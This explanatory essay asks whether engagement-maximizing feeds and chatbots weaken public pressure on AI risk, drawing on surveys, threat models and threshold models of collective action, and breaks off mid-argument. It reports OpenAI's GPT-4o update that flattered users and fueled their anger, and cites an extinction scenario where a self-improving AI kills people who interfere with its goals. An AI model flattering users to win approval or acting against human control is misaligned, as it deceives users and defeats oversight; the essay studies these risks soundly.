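# Does engagement-maximizing technology erode a society's capacity to respond to AI risk?

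## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

Engagement maximization means designing or training a product to increase the time, messages or return visits it gets from users. Social media feeds are the familiar example, and critics now say that chatbots, programs that use artificial intelligence (AI) to hold conversations, are built the same way. Some writers argue that the practice harms society as well as individual users. They think people who spend their evenings on feeds and take their worries to chatbots become less informed, less connected and less willing to act together, and so put less pressure on governments to deal with the dangers of AI. Others reply that the same products help people organize, that the harms have already led to laws, or that AI policy depends on things other than mass attention.

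The dispute is about response capacity, which is a society's ability to notice a danger, agree that it matters, press for action and get institutions to act in time. If the critics are right, engagement-maximizing products are a risk factor. A risk factor, such as a dead smoke alarm, weakens the defenses against a catastrophe but does not itself cause one.

"AI risk" covers dangers ranging from emotional dependence on chatbots to human extinction, which some experts think plausible and others dismiss. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes both, and sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated answers to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible.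 Systemic risks come from wide deployment and include job losses, damage to people's ability to make their own decisions, and emotional dependence on chatbots.

These dangers require different responses from a society. Harm to users produces victims whom voters and legislators can see. There may be no earlier case of severe loss of control to learn from, so governments would have to act on warnings. A country could deal well with harm to users and still fail to address loss of control.

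### How a product maximizes engagement

A feed is a ranking. By X's own description, the "For You" page on that social network gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the site, and a model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each one. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, the model predicts 15 reactions, among them liking, replying, sharing, clicking, watching a video and lingering on the post, as well as negative ones such as blocking or reporting the author. The system combines the estimates into one score:

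score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Here each p is the estimated probability of a reaction, and each w is the weight the company gives that reaction. The items with the highest scores go to the top.

The weights strongly affect which posts rank highest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 20. A careful explainer that 10% of readers would like and 0.5% would reply to scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. An insult that 4% would like and 3% would reply to scores 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64, so it ranks higher. Twitter (now X) has used a formula that favored replies in this way. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, pointed to a file in the code that the company released in 2023. In that formula, a reply counted for far more than a like, and a reply that the post's author then answered counted as much as 75 retweets.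 Such a formula can promote angry posts even if nobody at the company wants them. None of the 15 reactions in the newer code measures whether a post is true.

The pressure to maximize engagement reaches a chatbot through training, since a chatbot has no list of posts to rank. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score reflects correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The new version praised users, endorsed their doubts and fueled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.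 In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

Approval and engagement are different, though. Training on thumbs-up ratings rewards pleasing answers, and OpenAI's account does not show that anyone trained the model on time spent or messages sent. But before a release, OpenAI tries a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their preferences between versions and their usage patterns. The flattering version did well on this test, and OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. A firm that chooses between models partly by how much people use them can drift toward more engaging models even if it never trains on engagement directly.

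Retention features give users reasons to come back. For example, a chatbot may remember last week's conversation, keep a name and a personality, or send the first message of the day. These features matter most in companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, which are designed or used mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. People mostly use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT for tasks and information, but some also go to them for comfort.

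### The five links

The claim that these products erode the response to AI risk is really five claims, each resting on the one before:

1. People use engagement-maximizing products heavily.
2. That use changes their time, knowledge, mood or relationships.
3. Those changes make them participate less, or make them less alert to danger.
4. Lower participation weakens the pressure on governments.
5. Weaker pressure makes the response to AI risk worse.

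If any one of these is false, the argument fails, however strong the evidence for the other four. The products might still do harm, but they would not erode society's capacity to respond to AI risk in the way described here.

Heavy use is the easiest part to establish, but it proves little alone. The usual argument for the next step is displacement, the loss of one activity because another takes its time or meets the same need. An hour with a chatbot takes time from civic life only if the user would otherwise have spent it on something like a club meeting rather than on television. A chatbot could also, in principle, displace a two-hour visit to a friend in ten minutes, by giving the reassurance the user would have gone there for.

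"Participation" can be civic or political, and the two can change independently. Civic participation is taking part in associations, community work and public meetings. Political participation is trying to influence government, such as by voting, protesting, petitioning, donating or contacting officials. Someone can quit a choir and still vote in every election, so a study that finds a fall in club membership does not show a fall in political pressure. However, clubs may be where many people are first asked to do something political.

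Pressure on governments also depends on salience, which is how much an issue affects what people think about and how they vote. Salience is distinct from opinion. In February 2026, 63% of US adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that AI is advancing too quickly, but a person can hold that opinion for years without writing to a senator. The critics' claim could therefore be true even if people stay worried about AI, as long as they do nothing about it. The final link, from pressure to policy, fails if governments act on AI for other reasons, or if public pressure leads them to adopt measures that don't address the serious dangers.

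Nobody has measured the whole chain. Bengio and colleagues consider a similar one, in which damage to individual autonomy builds up across political and social systems until it affects society as a whole. They call such possibilities "highly speculative" and note that methods for detecting them do not exist yet. They also mention "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control weakens without any system seizing it. The claim about engagement is narrower, since it concerns people who could still press for safeguards but don't.

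### Products that agitate and products that soothe

Social feeds and chatbots may have opposite political effects, though much of the argument over engagement treats them as one phenomenon. Many feeds hold people's attention by agitating them with conflict, alarm and grievance, while many companion chatbots soothe people and hold their attention by being patient, agreeable and always available.

Agitated people may well protest, donate and vote more. The damage, if any, would be to another part of response capacity, the ability to agree that a danger matters, because each side comes to see the other as the danger. A soothing product might leave people's beliefs about AI unchanged but relieve the loneliness, boredom or unease that would have led some of them to attend a meeting. The prediction of lower participation therefore fits soothing products much better than agitating ones, and a finding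 that Facebook agitates people is not evidence either way about Replika.

A product's type is only a rough guide to its effect. The GPT-4o update produced an assistant that could fuel anger, while many feeds show innocuous material such as cooking videos. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results from a survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, whose most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity, ahead of passing time and reducing stress. Studies need to record the emotional state in which a product leaves its users, which most surveys of use do not measure.

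### How many people use chatbots, and for what

In a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 49% said they use a chatbot and roughly a quarter said they use one daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). In August 2024, 33% said they used one, though Pew has since changed the wording. Most of this use is practical. 42% of all adults search for information with chatbots, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work.

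Emotional use is much rarer. One in ten adults uses a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and among adults under 30, one in five seeks emotional support from one. Pew Research Center found that 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship. About 3% of adults use Character.AI, the only companion product on Pew's list, while 44% use ChatGPT, so most emotional use probably happens on general-purpose assistants.

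These figures limit how much chatbots can currently be reducing national political participation. If everyone who uses a chatbot for companionship had been as politically active as the average adult and then gave up politics altogether, participation would fall by 4%. If the 10% who seek emotional support from chatbots each became a tenth less active, it would fall by 1%. A larger effect would require more users, users who had been unusually active, or effects on people who don't use chatbots, as when a local group closes because three of its regulars stopped coming.

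In the Pew survey, 72% of chatbot users said chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships with other people, 15% said they hurt and 13% said they help. Users were far more positive about the effect on how informed they are, with 58% saying chatbots help and 10% saying they hurt. These answers are weak evidence about displacement, because people can't reliably judge what they would otherwise have done with their time, but they do show that users have not noticed much of it.

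Young people use chatbots more, but published figures for emotional use vary widely. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots and about three in ten do so daily. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), from Common Sense Media, an advocacy group for children's online safety, put chatbot use at 67% among those aged 9 to 17. A year earlier, the same group had announced a more striking figure in *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions*. A fourth set of figures, from a mental health charity, appears in The Jed Foundation's *Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

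| Survey | Who answered | What the question counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, autumn 2025 | 1,458 US teens aged 13–17 | Chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | 1,204 US children aged 9–17 | Any AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 37% of AI users, about 32% of all |
| Common Sense Media, spring 2025 | 1,060 US teens aged 13–17 | Any use of an "AI companion" | Nearly 75% |
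| The Jed Foundation, October 2025 to April 2026 | Over 5,500 students at 21 schools and districts | Chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or distress | Nearly two-thirds |

Definitions explain much of the gap. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that the 2025 survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" and counted ChatGPT and Claude when teenagers used them that way, so the three-quarters figure is not the share of teenagers with an AI friend. The Jed Foundation's students attend schools enrolled with the foundation and are not a national sample. Pew's 12% is the safest figure for how many teenagers turn to a chatbot for emotional support, and it is close to Pew's figure for adults.

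Attachment, which is narrower still, means an emotional bond with a chatbot that makes losing or changing it painful. In the March 2026 survey, 42% of children who use AI daily said a month without it would be hard, but many of them use it for homework, and missing a homework tool is not attachment. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment. With 700 million weekly users, that would be about a million people.

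Social media feeds still reach far more young people than chatbots do. Most US teenagers use YouTube and TikTok every day, according to The Star's *Survey* (2025), and Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reports that chatbots have not come close to replacing social media for them.

### How to read the studies

Students in the Jed Foundation's survey who used AI when in distress were more likely to report poor mental health. Kayla Anderson, who leads the foundation's research, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the problem or whether students already in distress turn to AI. The same uncertainty applies to every comparison of heavy and light users, including comparisons of how often they vote.

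A randomized trial removes that doubt. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start, and compare them at the end. In a deactivation experiment, they pay some participants to stop using a product for a set time. But everyone else keeps using it. If a feed has changed how a whole town spends its evenings, a volunteer who quits for a month still lives in that town, and the trial will miss most of the change.

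Natural experiments can detect effects on whole communities, sometimes over decades. They use an accident of geography, timing or policy in place of random assignment. Suppose a ridge blocks a broadcast signal from some villages but not from their neighbors. If the villages were otherwise alike, a later difference in civic participation is probably due to the broadcasts. But the ridge may also have affected participation in other ways, such as by blocking a road, so researchers need to check for these.

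Studies often report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ on some outcome. On a bell-shaped scale, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations moves a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 moves that person to about the 69th. Researchers usually call 0.1 small, and a person might never notice a change in mood of that size. But an effect of 0.1 on voting is enough to decide a close election. If 60% of people vote, the standard deviation of voting (counting 1 for yes and 0 for no) is √(0.6 × 0.4), or 0.49, so an effect of 0.1 changes turnout by about five percentage points. A small study that finds "no effect" may be unable to rule out a change of that size.

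Trials and natural experiments can test whether products change how people spend their time, how they feel, what they know and how much they participate. They are much less useful for testing whether participation puts pressure on governments and whether that pressure changes policy, because researchers can't randomly assign passive publics to governments. The evidence on those links comes from elections, polls and the history of particular laws. There are few cases, and each has several possible explanations.

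## The case that engaging technology weakens the public response

The worry that pleasant technology makes citizens passive is older than the internet. In 1985 the media critic Neil Postman opened *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, a book about American television, by comparing two novels. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the government rules by pain, bans books and hides the truth. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, nobody has to ban books because nobody wants to read them, and people are so occupied with pleasures and trivialities that the truth makes no difference. Postman thought Americans had watched for the danger Orwell described but missed the one Huxley described.

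The difference matters for politics because censorship gives people a grievance and an opponent, which entertainment does not. Postman also argued that the telegraph and then television got people used to hearing news without acting on it, by bringing them a stream of reports about distant events they could do nothing about. By that reasoning, a viewer could follow every story about AI and still do nothing to help pass a law. Postman relied on comparisons, such as between politics on television and the hours-long debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas in 1858, and did not measure anyone's participation.

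### Attention as the first struggle

In *Stand Out of Our Light*, James Williams (2018), a former Google strategist who became a philosopher, applies the argument to phones and feeds. He calls freeing human attention a "prerequisite for the success of virtually all other struggles". People can't work on a problem they aren't attending to, so he thinks they must reform the products that direct their attention before they can win any other worthwhile reform.

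Williams distinguishes three kinds of attention, which he calls lights. The "spotlight" is the attention a person gives to the task at hand. Notifications interrupt it, and so does a news site that puts celebrity gossip next to a report on tax policy. Governments can also interrupt it deliberately. Williams cites an estimate that China's government produces 448 million social media posts a year to distract people from topics it wants to suppress. He doubts, though, that an isolated distraction does fundamental harm.

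Williams uses "starlight" to mean the ability to steer by longer-term goals and values. He noticed that he was writing posts to collect likes, even when he thought he had nothing worth saying. When a whole society loses this ability, people stop seeing what they have in common. He quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor's warning about a people "less capable of forming a common purpose and carrying it out".

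The "daylight" consists of reflection, memory, prediction, reasoning and the other capacities people use to decide what their goals should be. People who have lost the daylight, unlike those who have lost the starlight, can't tell that something is wrong. Williams worries that phones, which he says users check about 150 times a day, fill the idle moments in which people might have reflected.

In the case of AI risk, a person with a broken spotlight might miss the news that a company's safety test had failed. Without starlight, a person who cares about AI safety never acts on it, or spends the evening fighting with other people who care about it too. Without daylight, the person never works out what sort of future with AI to want. Williams doesn't expect a crisis to wake people up, because he thinks the change comes in such small steps that none will be bad enough to force a revolt.

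Williams describes his three lights as a way to explore the problem and doesn't claim they are scientific. Much of his evidence concerns individuals, such as a finding that people take 23 minutes on average to refocus after an interruption. His political evidence is less clearly tied to technology. He reports that the share of Americans who approve of military rule doubled in two decades, to one in six, and suggests that attention-seeking media helped weaken democratic values in many countries. But those two decades began before Facebook existed, and many other things changed during them.

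Williams's claim that attention must come first is also too strong. He credits moral outrage with helping to remove Hosni Mubarak from power in Egypt in 2011, and with finally getting a hearing in 2017 for the women who accused the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Both happened even though nobody had reformed the attention economy first. The weaker claim that distraction makes every other cause harder to win still stands, and it would be enough to make distraction a risk factor.

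### Where distraction would weaken the defenses

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, offer a model of how risk factors work. They describe three layers of defense. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing into a global one, and resilience lets humanity survive and recover if it does. A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three, so its probability is a product:

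p = c × g × e

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a danger has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, that the catastrophe then has a 20% chance of becoming global, and that a global catastrophe has a 5% chance of ending in extinction. The chance that the danger leads to extinction is then 0.1%. If public inattention raises the first chance to 12% and the second to 30%, the risk of extinction nearly doubles, to 0.18%, even though inattention doesn't start a catastrophe itself.

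Cotton-Barratt and colleagues list two failures, among others, that weaken the response layer. People may fail to recognize the danger, which lets it grow before anyone reacts, or fail to cooperate, which is more likely when trust falls or communication is poor. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't discuss distraction, but critics of engagement maximization accuse feeds and chatbots of causing both failures. If the critics are right, distraction would act most directly on the response layer. It has much less to do with resilience, which depends on things like food stores and isolated shelters.

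However, "response" in this model mostly begins once damage is under way. A law that requires companies to test AI systems before release counts as prevention. In one of the most extreme scenarios, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider an AI system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them from interfering with its goals. They expect the damage to grow in very few steps, leaving little chance to respond. A distracted public would do its harm earlier, by failing to demand prevention. In a slower crisis, such as growing dependence on AI for decisions, people would have longer to notice and correct the problem, and their attention would matter throughout.

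The model gives no way to estimate how large a risk factor distraction is. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave open whether working on underlying risk factors does more good than working on particular dangers.

### Culture, comfort and the state

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could slowly and permanently lose influence over their own societies without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI can replace people in most roles, that need disappears, along with the influence it gave them.

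Kulveit and colleagues give an account of culture close to Postman's. Harmful customs and ideologies have always needed human followers. This limited the damage they could do, because a community that ruined itself tended to lose out to others. AI systems could create and spread culture without needing human followers. They can also supply affection, patience and understanding that most people can't easily get from each other. Kulveit and colleagues say that societies slowly develop "antibodies" to new technologies, as when people learned to be wary of spam and social media algorithms, but they expect AI to bring subtler temptations, including "genuinely enchanting digital romantic partners", faster than people can learn to handle them. In their extreme case, people become passive consumers of a culture they no longer steer.

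In a separate argument about states, Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state to a "rentier state", which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Such a government has less reason to listen to its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers might behave the same way. It could also replace police officers and soldiers, who can refuse orders, with machines, and use surveillance to stop protests before they grow.

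In this scenario citizens would lose their leverage even if they paid full attention, and no change to feeds or chatbots would restore it. So only the cultural argument directly supports the claim about engagement. The two arguments are still connected, because if citizens' leverage is going to shrink, public pressure matters most now, and a decade of distraction would do more harm than in a country whose government will always need its people. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a state that protects its citizens from manipulative AI culture gains power over what they see. Their argument relies on incentives and historical analogy, and the evidence about rentier states comes mostly from oil producers.

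In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, the researchers Pat Pataranutaporn and Robert Mahari argue that debate about AI has concentrated on the wrong kind of threat. They complain that people worry about "subversion rather than seduction", imagining systems that escape human control and overlooking systems that people won't want to give up. They question whether anyone can meaningfully consent to a relationship with a chatbot when, for many people, the alternative is no relationship at all. They also found lawmakers uninterested in the problem, but they wrote before the first US state laws on companion chatbots.

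Pataranutaporn and Mahari found that sexual role-playing was the second most popular use of ChatGPT in a million interaction logs. This is hard to reconcile with the Pew survey, in which companionship was a rare use. The logs may not represent all users, and a few heavy users can produce a large share of the conversations.

*Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) states most directly how comfort could weaken politics. The researchers work at Google and Google DeepMind, which build chatbots. They object that developers train chatbots on what users like in the moment, and so miss harms that build up over months or years, including political harm. In the past, they argue, public crises and local hardships produced shared grief, solidarity and outrage, which pushed people to recognize a problem and act on it. If people take those feelings to personal chatbots,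 they get relief in private and the shared pressure weakens. Denton and colleagues describe people who are "emotionally pacified" but detached from the feelings that democratic participation needs.

Denton and colleagues also warn of the opposite danger, that chatbots which keep users engaged by stirring up strong emotions could make the public more anxious, hostile and distrustful. Because both effects are possible, researchers have another reason to test soothing and agitating products separately. The argument about relief also holds only if large parts of a community turn to AI for emotional support, and so far about one in ten US adults does. Denton and colleagues reason about whole societies from studies of individual users, and do not test the political claim.

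### Four mechanisms

These writers describe several processes, each of which would produce different evidence. Four of them could reduce the pressure on governments to deal with AI risk. People may lose time to the technology, feel less aggrieved, have weaker ties to one another, and become attached to the provider.

The most familiar form of displacement is lost time. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued that television took time away from civic life. If engaging technology does the same, time diaries should show people spending fewer hours on meetings and campaigns.

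Technology may reduce people's sense of grievance in very little time. A worker who fears that AI will replace her might tell a chatbot about it for ten minutes, feel better and skip the union meeting. She would know as much about the danger as before and have the whole evening free, so neither a quiz nor a time diary would detect the change. But relief can also help people act. Someone too anxious to speak in public may need to calm down before attending a meeting, and Denton and colleagues note that rehearsing a difficult conversation with an AI can make people more confident in the real one.

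Weaker human ties would reduce the public response more slowly. People often go to a first protest or public meeting because a friend is going, and a person with fewer friends gets fewer invitations. Denton and colleagues cite research suggesting that flattering chatbots make users less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict, and fear that people used to one-sided affirmation will find human company too much effort. This could also affect people who never use a chatbot, because they lose a friend when a chatbot user lets the friendship lapse.

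Attachment to the provider can make people politically active rather than passive. A user who loves a chatbot may fight any rule that would change it or shut it down, as some GPT-4o users fought OpenAI's decision to withdraw the model. Political participation then rises while pressure for safeguards falls. A study would need to record what people were asking for, because counting only petitions and letters to officials would miss the problem. If dealing with a dangerous AI system ever means switching it off, attachment is the mechanism most likely to hinder that.

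### How one person can stop a crowd

People who agree with the critics might concede that most of these effects are small for any one person, but argue that they can still stop collective action, because people watch each other before they join in.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how this could happen. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he gave each person a threshold, the number of other people who must act before that person does. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and other choices that depend on what others do.

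Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a protest once a certain number of others have joined. That number, the person's threshold, is 0 for one person, 1 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins next, and the protest grows by one person at a time until all 100 have joined.

Suppose the person with threshold 1 becomes slightly more reluctant, perhaps after a comforting talk with a chatbot, and now has a threshold of 2. The first person still starts protesting, but everyone else now needs to see at least two protesters before joining, so the protest ends with one person. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, and a survey of the crowd would find almost no difference.

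Where the change occurs matters as much as its size. If the person with threshold 60 moves to 61 instead, the protest stops at 60 people. If the last person moves from 99 to 100, the protest loses only that person. In this model, a small agitating effect can also change the outcome as much as a small soothing one. If an alarming post lowers one of the two thresholds of 2 back to 1, the failed protest becomes a protest of 100.

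Granovetter's general rule is:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

Here r(t) is the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. The crowd stops growing when F(r) = r. Applying the rule to a very large crowd, with thresholds that follow a bell curve, shows why the example doesn't generalize. Suppose a product makes everyone a little more reluctant, so that the average threshold rises from 25% of the crowd to 26%. The outcome depends on how widely people's thresholds vary:

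| Standard deviation of thresholds | Share who join, average threshold 25% | Share who join, average threshold 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 12.5 points | Nearly 100% | About 4% |
| 20 points | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The same small change destroys one protest and hardly affects the other two. Granovetter found that, with an average threshold of 25, the tipping point comes at a standard deviation of about 12.2. A small change has a large effect only on crowds close to that point. Nobody has measured the thresholds of people who might demand rules for AI, so we can't use the model to predict whether a slight loss of interest would destroy such a movement or leave it unaffected.

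The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 is also unusually fragile. Granovetter calculated that if crowds of 100 formed at random in a city where thresholds were spread evenly over this range, 37% would have nobody willing to start, and another 14% would have one starter but nobody willing to go second. More than half of these protests would therefore fail even without a chatbot's influence.

Friendships can spread a protest or stop it. Suppose a friend's behavior counts twice as much as a stranger's, and a woman with a threshold of 50% sees that 48 of 100 people have joined. If she knows nobody, she stays out. If she has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them have joined, the weighted share is (15 × 2 + 33) / 120, or 52.5%, and she joins. This fits the worry that weaker human ties could make people less likely to join. But when Granovetter's team added friendships to the crowd with thresholds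 from 0 to 99, the most common result was a protest of one, because friends' influence broke the chain of people joining.

A later study makes the example look weaker still, at least for large groups. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, call evenly spread thresholds empirically implausible. They also drop the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their version, someone whose threshold has not quite been reached may join anyway, with probability

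1 / (1 + e^(0.2 × (T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage already taking part. In the protest that stopped at one person, each of the two people with a threshold of 2 would now have about a 45% chance of joining at the next step. The missing person no longer blocks everyone else.

Macy and Evtushenko simulated groups of 100 at Granovetter's tipping point. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation. When behavior was slightly random, all of them did within 25 steps, and groups of 1,000 did within 10. These are simulations, not records of real protests, but they suggest that a national movement could survive many small gaps in participation if enough people cared about the cause. Distraction would then have to lower interest across much of the public to do serious damage. Groups of ten remained highly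 unpredictable even with randomness, so a local campaign could still fail because one person stayed home.

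## The case that the response survives or depends on something else

One group of opponents thinks that engaging technology brings people into politics at least as often as it keeps them out. People can learn about a protest, for example, from the same product that distracts them from it. Other opponents accept that the public may be distracted but doubt that this matters much, because experts, officials, companies and rival governments decide most AI policy. If the second group is right that public attention hardly affects policy, then the first group's argument is weaker too, since technology that mobilizes the public won't do much for AI safety either.

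### Tools for organizers

In Granovetter's model, people join a protest once they see enough others taking part, and a feed can show them protesters in other places. The protest in the earlier example stopped at one person because nobody had a threshold of 1. Suppose everyone in that crowd watches a video of five protesters in another town and counts them as if they were neighbors. Six people now have thresholds low enough to join at once, which brings the visible total to 11, and the protest grows until all 100 have joined.

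Feeds also carry news to people who did not look for it. Someone who opens an app for football clips may see a report on an AI company's failed safety test. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 UK adults just after the July 2024 general election. Over the previous four weeks, 36% had got political information from social media, compared with 54% from television and 27% from newspapers. The survey does not show how many of those who got it from social media had gone looking for it.

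Nepal is a recent example of online organizing. In September 2025, young people in Kathmandu protested against corruption and the government's decision to block several social media platforms. The Carnegie Endowment's *From Streets to Discord* (2025) recounts that at least 19 people died in a police crackdown, and that the next day protesters set fire to parliament and the prime minister resigned. According to Context's *How Gen Z toppled Nepal's government* (2025), activists then used Discord, a group chat app, to discuss who should lead the country. A former chief justice became interim prime minister.

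Nepal's protesters were partly defending their access to the platforms, so the case fits both the view that social media helps people organize and the worry that people will fight for products they are attached to. Discord is also mainly a place where people join groups and talk, so we can infer little about ranked feeds from its usefulness.

Chatbots can also reduce the work of organizing. In Kenya in 2024, protesters against a Finance Bill that would raise taxes built one custom AI tool to share information about the bill and another, "Corrupt Politicians GPT", to share information about politicians' wrongdoing. The example comes from *AI for Civil Society* (2024), a report by the National Endowment for Democracy, an American organization that supports democracy abroad.

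*AI for Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian, 2026) reports on a Harvard workshop where organizers, technologists and scholars discussed AI tools for organizing. AI can clean data, draft messages and summarize what canvassers hear. A chatbot can also contact supporters and check whether they did what they said they would. Organizers who had tried this were surprised that many people responded well even when they knew they were talking to a machine, and suspected that people liked feeling heard. Critics fear this quality in companion chatbots, but here it might lead someone to attend a meeting. In UK trials reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), short chatbot conversations made people considerably more likely to sign real petitions, though the effect was mostly among those who already sympathized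 with the cause.

Some of the best objections to this optimism came from the same workshop. Social media let activists reach millions of strangers almost overnight, but relying on it may have drawn effort away from local organizing and left movements "broad and brittle". AI could also weaken movements, because volunteers learn to organize partly by doing routine tasks, and a movement that gives those tasks to AI may train fewer organizers. Large numbers aren't enough to win, either. In Tech Policy Press' *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth says the opponents of mass movements have become better at defeating them.

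Protest is also only one part of response capacity, and people who are good at protesting may be bad at agreeing on what to do. Flanigan, Foos and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, describe AI tools that could help with agreement, and discuss vTaiwan, a Taiwanese process for consulting the public online, and Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which drafts statements that people with different opinions might all accept. They think that AI's effect on democracy depends on how organizations adopt it, competition, regulation and political leadership, as well as its capabilities. A government could therefore ignore the results of public discussion even if the country has excellent tools for it.

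### Cheap expertise

The economist Lionel Page thinks AI could shift power toward citizens. *Power to the laypeople!* (Page, 2026) argues that AI will weaken experts' authority over everyone else, and *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) applies the idea to politicians. Most voters lack the time and skill to check a minister's claim against the evidence and against what the minister said three years ago, but an AI agent could do it almost at once. Politicians who expected such checks would have more reason to avoid dubious claims. Page's example of automated scrutiny is a 2016 Brazilian project in which activists used software called Rosie to flag suspicious expense claims by members of parliament.

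If Page is right, voters would no longer need a specialist to find out whether an AI company had kept a safety promise. Experiments support the first step, that people learn about politics from chatbots. Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 UK residents to research topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost the same amount, and the chatbot group took about two minutes less. In a separate trial, the researchers told a chatbot to flatter its users or to push them toward one side. People who used these versions learned as much as people who used the ordinary one, which is evidence against the fear that a flattering chatbot must leave its users misinformed. However, the sessions were short, and the models date from 2024.

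Taylor and Richey found in *AI chatbots and political learning* that Americans learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google, and more than people who had neither. So chatbots will make the public better informed only if they lead people to look up things they would otherwise have ignored. *BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, provides some evidence that they do. In that study, some California voters got a chatbot that used the state's official voter guide to answer questions, and others got the guide itself. The chatbot users did 18% better on detailed questions and were 73% more likely to look into ballot measures beyond the one they had been assigned.

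A week later, when neither group could consult its source, the chatbot users scored no higher than the others. Ash and colleagues also found no clear effect on turnout. Better information may not lead to action in any case. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight ways for a chatbot to persuade people, the one that relied on facts about the issue did the most to change opinions and the least to get petitions signed.

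Page's optimism depends on AI agents serving each user's interests and on the companies behind them having little central influence over what they say. A chatbot trained to keep its user talking fails the first condition. BallotBot met it, but researchers built it to answer questions about a ballot, and nobody made money by keeping voters in conversation. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that AI can inform citizens than that engagement-maximizing AI will.

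Page also describes the opposite outcome. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, needed around 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants to monitor about 16 million people, roughly one employee or informant for every 60 people. AI could let a government assign an agent to every citizen at a fraction of the cost. People in such a country might know exactly what was wrong and still be too frightened to organize.

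### Harms that people can see

Williams expects the harm from distraction to arrive in steps too small to provoke a revolt. Chatbots may be an exception, because some of the harms people attribute to them are sudden and shocking. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) cites child suicides, shootings and the radicalization of young people as reasons for new rules. Ambrose also counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in US states by August 2026, and several in Congress.

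If this pattern holds, engagement maximization partly limits itself. The harder a product is to stop using, the more users it visibly harms, and the sooner legislators act. Legislators might also gain knowledge and staff that help them with other AI risks later.

But these bills may not pass, and they mostly concern harm to users. Falling attendance at public meetings has no identifiable victims whose parents could testify to a legislature, nor does a loss of control over AI that hasn't happened yet.

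### Whether attention is what is missing

The second view begins from a different question, which is what a government would still lack if everyone were paying attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country scores 0.8 for public pressure, 0.3 for expertise in government and 0.5 for the ability of its institutions to act. If the scarcest of these sets the limit, then:

response = min(0.8, 0.3, 0.5) = 0.3

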